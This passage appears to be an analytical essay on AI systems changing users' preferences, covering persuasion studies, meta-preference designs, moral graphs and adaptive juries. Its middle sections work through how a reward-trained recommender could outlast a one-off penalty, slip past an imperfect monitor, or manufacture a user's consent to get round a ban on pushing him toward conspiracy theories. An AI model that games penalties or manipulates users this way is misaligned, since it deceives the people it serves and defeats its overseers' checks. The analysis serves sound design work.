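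An effect that fades within one task is closer to a change of mood than to what happened to Bob. It may still matter if people make the decision while it lasts. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether to take a job in another city and reply to the offer that evening. The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and co-authors in which people chatted with a bot for five minutes. Bots instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. Participants found the two kinds of bot about equally likeable and convincing.

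Longer use of an AI system can change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants used an AI system every day for 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters with it, the share who would rather take such matters to AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent. It rose from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those free to discuss anything, and fell from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent among those assigned to impersonal subjects. The groups started from different levels, but they still differed in how much they changed after the researchers accounted for this.

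These people may have acquired a new taste, or they may have learned that the AI was a better listener than they had expected. In the second case only their beliefs changed, as with the residents who had feared that shops would close. Or talking to other people may have become less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that effect for assistants that flatter their users and agree too readily. An assistant that made friends seem like hard work would compare better with them even if its own conversation never improved.

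None of these measurements shows whether people welcomed the change. Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer to that question in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her own values. Even the most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

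In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who volunteer feedback may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues allow that some users may want to hand over decisions. But the approval did not always last. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them.

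A developer who trained a model on ratings given during the conversation could end up rewarding both kinds of exchange. Asking users again a month later would identify many of the messages they regretted. But a man who still believed the conspiracy theory would probably give the conversation another thumbs-up.

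## Building metapreferences into a learning system

Diana, tired on her sofa, doesn't want to exercise but may well wish she did, whereas the recommender's user presumably had no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. The two cases had identical scores, so all eight objectives had to treat them alike. A developer who also knew which preferences each person wanted to have could let the trainer nudge Diana to exercise and stop the recommender from pushing its user toward conspiracy theories.

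In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that only knowledge of users' meta-preferences will separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They were responding to proposals that judge a change by its cause. Carroll and colleagues, for example, had penalised a simulated recommender for moving users' preferences away from where a random feed would have taken them. But some people use a recommender because they hope it will change them. A man who plays a jazz playlist every evening to learn to like jazz would get little help from a system that tried to leave his tastes alone.

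A rule against spreading false beliefs already separates the conspiracy recommender from Diana's trainer, so "nothing else" is too strong. But following that rule only means that the trainer isn't deceiving Diana, and it is hard to see what besides her own wish could make the nudge welcome.

Ashton and Franklin combine what a person likes with how she feels about liking it:

| | She likes it | She dislikes it |
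|---|---|---|
| She is glad of this | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| She wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Diana dislikes exercise but wishes she didn't, so her dislike is a guilty hatred. Someone who enjoys a film and wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who dislikes gossip and is proud of disliking it has a righteous hatred. A recommender that records only clicks can distinguish likes from dislikes, but it can't tell which of them people wish they didn't have.

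Even the rows don't determine what the system should do. Ashton and Franklin point out that a person with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it, so they treat preferences about one's future preferences separately. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to learn to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A system can fail him by putting him off mushrooms for good, or by never showing him a mushroom recipe.

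People also care how their wants change. The mushroom hater might welcome cookery lessons but object to advertisements designed to influence him without his noticing, even if both left him equally fond of mushrooms. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call this kind of preference a preference-change preference, and they use Colburn's account of covert influence to explain why people object to subliminal methods. But telling people about a method doesn't make it acceptable. Ashton and Franklin think someone can know exactly how a system is manipulating her and still be manipulated.

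### Asking before the change

The most direct way to use a metapreference is to ask the user for it. In Ashton and Franklin's proposal, a recommender would predict how an item would change the user's preferences, show her the prediction, and recommend the item only if she agreed. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers what a film contains before they watch it. The recommender could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred from a few evenings that she loves 1970s musicals, she could correct it, and it could treat those evenings as an anomaly.

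A film certificate is much easier to produce than a forecast about a particular viewer, since it only describes the film. Asking about one item at a time would also miss slow changes, such as the drift from small bets to heavy gambling. The system would have to ask about the long-term result, for instance by telling a user how much people who follow its suggestions usually bet after six months and asking whether the user wants that.

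Consent should also expire. Derek, the would-be poet, would agree to be encouraged and then come to hate the life. If his agreement lapsed every few months, he could decline to renew it. Expiry would not protect a converted conspiracy theorist, who would gladly renew his consent, so he is protected only if he refuses it beforehand.

### Why a single penalty fails

Suppose a user has refused. The developers still have to make her refusal count in training, and the obvious way is to subtract something from the system's score if it changes her anyway. In the conspiracy example, pushing at each of H steps earned 100H − 200 and doing nothing earned 10H. With a one-off penalty of 500, pushing earns

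100H − 200 − 500 = 100H − 700.

| Steps | Push and pay the penalty | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −200 | 50 |
| 10 | 300 | 100 |

Over five steps, the system does better by leaving the user alone. Over ten, it does better by pushing the user and incurring the penalty, and the switch comes at the eighth step. The developers could raise the penalty, but to deter pushing it must exceed 90H − 200, where H is the number of steps. That threshold is 700 for ten steps and 89,800 for a thousand, and an assistant that talks to someone daily for ten years has more than 3,600 steps.

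A recurring penalty works better. If the system loses 90 every time it pushes, pushing earns 10H − 200, which is always less than 10H. But 90 is right only for these scores, and it would soon be too small if the user's enthusiasm kept growing.

With a ban, the developers remove pushing without consent from the policies the system can choose. The most reward it can then get is 10H. The reward it would have got by pushing doesn't affect its choice, however many steps it runs.

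A penalty alone does not ban a behaviour. If a monitor has a 90 per cent chance of detecting that the system has pushed someone, and the developers then subtract 500 from its reward, the expected penalty is 450. The system will still push people if doing so gains it more than that over enough steps. A separate program that removes forbidden items before the recommender ranks anything is closer to a real ban, if it can identify those items.

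### Letting wishes adjust the weight of wants

A ban suits a clear refusal, but people also have many milder wishes about their wants, and some of these conflict. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, proposed a way to combine these wishes. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his method as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring.

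Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. In each, a person imagines two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, and prefers one to the other. The system finds these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could create preferences that weren't there before. It weights each one by how strongly the person holds it. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person hasn't thought about, and adds them up into a single utility function.

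Metapreferences come in before the final sum, where they raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* summarises the procedure as sorting preferences by level and then combining them from the top down. In a simple version, a wish of weight m against a preference of weight w leaves that preference with a weight of

max(0, w − m).

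Suppose a woman's desire to keep scrolling has weight 6, her desire to read her book has weight 4, and she wishes she cared less about scrolling. The weight of that wish is subtracted from the weight of scrolling. If the wish has weight 1, scrolling still wins by 5 to 4, but if it has weight 3, reading wins by 4 to 3. This respects a caution from Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, that a weak metapreference should not automatically override a strong preference.

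*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has a metapreference that only its preferences about the bins should matter. It also has two weaker preferences about the conveyor belt, and the metapreference cancels both because its full weight counts against each one separately. The same rule could be harsh on people. If someone has ten small pleasures of weight 1 each and a wish of weight 2 to be a more serious person, the wish reduces all ten to nothing, even though together they outweigh it five to one.

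People can also have preferences about how a system learns what they want. One person may want her calm judgements to count for more than her excited ones. But Franklin and colleagues note that others may feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, so a designer who always favours calm reflection overrules them without asking.

Armstrong expects that people will tend to reject the machine's result when told "this is what you really prefer", partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving them in building the function, and says that if we were confident it was safe, we might also want the AI to steer people subtly towards it. Anyone with a preference about how her preferences change would have good reason to object to this steering, even if she liked the function.

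### Asking which values are wiser

Armstrong's method works with one person's preferences at one time. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead collect the values of many people and ask which changes in values make someone wiser. They define a value as something a person looks for when making a choice, and not merely as a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will want one that is open and where they can talk closely, but only the closeness counts as a value.

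Each participant picks one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, and a third user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks about choices she has made, or what someone she admires would pay attention to. It turns her answers into a short "values card", which she can edit.

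GPT-4 also writes stories about fictional people who move from the value on one card to the value on another. Participants read three of these and say whether the character became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. When a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new. They call the result a moral graph.

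They tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, who typically took 15 minutes. Of these, 97 per cent arrived at a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder". The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

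The researchers used PageRank to find the wisest values. This algorithm gives an arrow more weight if the value it comes from has itself attracted arrows. They focused especially on "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among participants who had considered or had an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is attractive because the algorithm had no information about who had relevant experience. However, this is only one value, and it came up in about 13 of the 60 conversations with those participants.

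The weak point is the stories, which the researchers had GPT-4 write to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. People may have voted for a change only because its story was persuasive, a risk the researchers acknowledge. They could test for this by having GPT-4 write an equally good story about the opposite change. If people approved of both, the arrow would be very weak evidence that the original change was a gain in wisdom.

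A vote for an arrow in the graph isn't quite a metapreference, either. A woman can agree that a character grew wiser by learning to speak up without wanting to speak up more herself. A chatbot that learned from the graph might then encourage her to speak up more, though she has never said she wants to.

### Reasons, institutions and changing juries

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Klingefjord and Lowe, set out a broader programme. They doubt that adding metapreferences can repair a system built on preferences. A preference ranking contains no reasons, so someone who puts her career before her friends looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Developers who add metapreferences or launder the ranking still need an outside judgement about what counts as a distortion, as economists did with the apple and the chocolate bar.

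Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in a structured form that includes what each value is for. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, for example, an assistant would find out whether she cares about enjoying physical activity or about her test results before planning anything. They consider this work still mostly theoretical. They leave some problems open, including how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

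"Full-stack" means that institutions need aligning too. A company that earns money from time spent on its site has a reason to ignore users who wish they spent less time there. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay the maker of an assistant according to how much they benefited. Unlike the designs above, this would address the maker's incentive to push users. But someone would have to measure the benefit, and if the measure were the users' own approval at the end of the year, the maker could again earn more by changing the users so that they approved.

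Other researchers have worked on keeping up with people whose values change. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* observes, alignment methods often aim at a fixed set of values or at a snapshot of what each user currently seems to prefer. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a cheap way to update the snapshot. Developers use a large set of comparisons to learn a few basic scoring functions, V, and describe each person n by a short list of weights, wₙ, so that her reward function is

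Rₙ = wₙV.

A jury of these personal models ranks the AI's possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Some years later, the developers ask new people a few questions, work out their weights, and add them to the pool of jurors without having to learn V again.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with hand-picked weights on six moral concerns, including care, equality and authority. The fitted models ranked pairs of answers correctly 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven cases out of nine, but juries that mixed the centuries did so for only one question out of three. Whoever picks the voting rule may therefore have the most influence when people disagree most. The test shows that the method can recover weights like these, but not that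 real people's values change in this way.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the population's. The gap is at most the error in estimating jurors' weights, plus the error from having a limited number of jurors, plus

(ω − 1)δ / 2,

where ω is the number of recruitment rounds still on the jury and δ is the most that the population's values can move between rounds. If δ is 0.02 and the jury keeps eleven rounds, the last term is 0.1. Keeping fewer rounds makes that term smaller but leaves fewer jurors.

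The proof is the same whatever caused the values to change. If a recommender had converted half the population to conspiracy theories, a jury that tracked the population perfectly would be half conspiracy theorists. Freedman's pipeline adapts to changes in values after they happen, without evaluating them.

### When the system changes the wish as well

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could respect its users' metapreferences and still manipulate them by changing the metapreferences first. They don't know how easy this would be, but they expect metapreferences to be fairly stable. A new burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But in Rahman, Sadek and Desai's experiment, a short conversation with a chatbot shifted what people said they valued, though only briefly.

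If a system can produce consent, a ban on changing people without it turns back into a one-off cost. Suppose it takes five steps of persuasion, at −100 each, to make the recommender's user want to be a conspiracy theorist, after which pushing him pays as before. The total over H steps is

−500 + 100(H − 5) − 200 = 100H − 1,200,

which beats 10H from the fourteenth step onwards. The ban holds at any length only if it also covers persuading people to give permission.

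Developers could test whether a new feature changes what users want to want by recording those wishes beforehand, giving the feature to a random half of the users, and asking everyone again some months later. If wishes in that half drift towards whatever is easiest for the system to supply, and wishes in the other half don't, the feature is probably responsible. The developers could then revert to the permissions users gave before they had the feature. It would also help to request permission through a separate program whose score doesn't depend on the answer, and to do so after the user has spent a few weeks away from the system.

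Even an honest question can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe asking as an intervention, and cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survived but not when told how many died. Phrasing the question in several ways, as Ferreira advised, would at least show which wishes depend on the wording.

### When users report ideals they don't hold

A user tells her news app that she would like to care more about foreign affairs. It fills her feed with stories about foreign affairs, and she stops opening the app. Perhaps she said what she thought a serious person would say.

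Klingefjord and colleagues try to avoid this by asking about choices people have made. They reason that it is harder to invent what you paid attention to than to repeat a slogan. Participants who began with ideological statements were just as likely as others to say that the final values expressed what they cared about. That suggests they didn't feel tricked by the interview, but people can also feel well represented by a description that flatters them.

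Guided reflection may help. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through a dialogue to work out what they value before an AI acts on it. A user might discover that she doesn't mind preferring celebrity news. But Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue it is hard to tell what a user would have said herself from what she accepted at the model's suggestion. The developer could record who raised each ideal first and give little weight to those the user only agreed to.

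Her choices when she has a real option are more informative. The app could give her the serious feed for a fortnight and let her switch back to the old one with one tap. If she switches to the old feed every night and back every morning, she probably does hold the ideal and has trouble living up to it. The app could then let her set a limit in the morning that still applies at night. If she switches once and stays with the old feed, the developer should lower the weight on her stated wish but leave the serious feed where she can find it, because she may have tired of that particular feed and still want to follow the news.

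### When people endorse their own subordination

Lena, the brickyard worker who thinks it improper for a woman to ask for a man's wage, may also be glad that she thinks so. Her approval adds little evidence if the same upbringing produced both attitudes, yet every design here would act on it. She would refuse to consent to any attempt to change her mind. Armstrong's method would leave her reluctance at full weight, since she has no wish that counts against it. He accepts that his method, though meant to remove preferences that rest on factual errors, would give a bigoted person a bigoted utility function. In a moral graph, a majority brought up like Lena could vote that accepting a low position is wiser than asking for fair treatment. Freedman gave the simulated sixteenth-century jurors negative weights on equality, on average, and a jury of them is supposed to vote by those weights.

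A designer can't tell from Lena's answers whether this has happened. As with Jayamma, he would have to compare her with men on the same low pay and with women in yards that pay everyone equally. Even if only women in yards like hers thought it improper to ask, he would still need some other reason to think the attitude is bad for her.

*Position* (2026) argues that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences where they conflict with fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An assistant built this way would not help the brickyard underpay Lena if the law requires equal pay. Even without such a law, it would still not mislead her about what the men earn, though she may already know and think the difference is right.

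A designer could go further and have the assistant try to change Lena's mind. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health services already shape preferences deliberately, and that feminist scholars have long refused to take preferences formed under inequality at face value. But voters have some control over schools and health services, whereas Lena has none over the company that makes her assistant.

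Offering more options avoids much of this difficulty. Lena values a wage of 100 at only 70 when she has to ask for it. Because she objects to asking, the assistant could look for employers who post a single wage of 100 for everybody, and she could take such a job without changing her mind about anything. The assistant should show her these jobs even though her record suggests that she is content with 80.

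After a year, the assistant could show Lena what she said at the start and ask her, in private, whether she still wants it to accept the lower wage for her when she would have to ask for more. Her new workplace will have influenced her answer, just as the brickyard influenced the old one, but by then she will have worked under both arrangements. If she says she would still rather not ask, the assistant can keep looking for jobs with posted wages.
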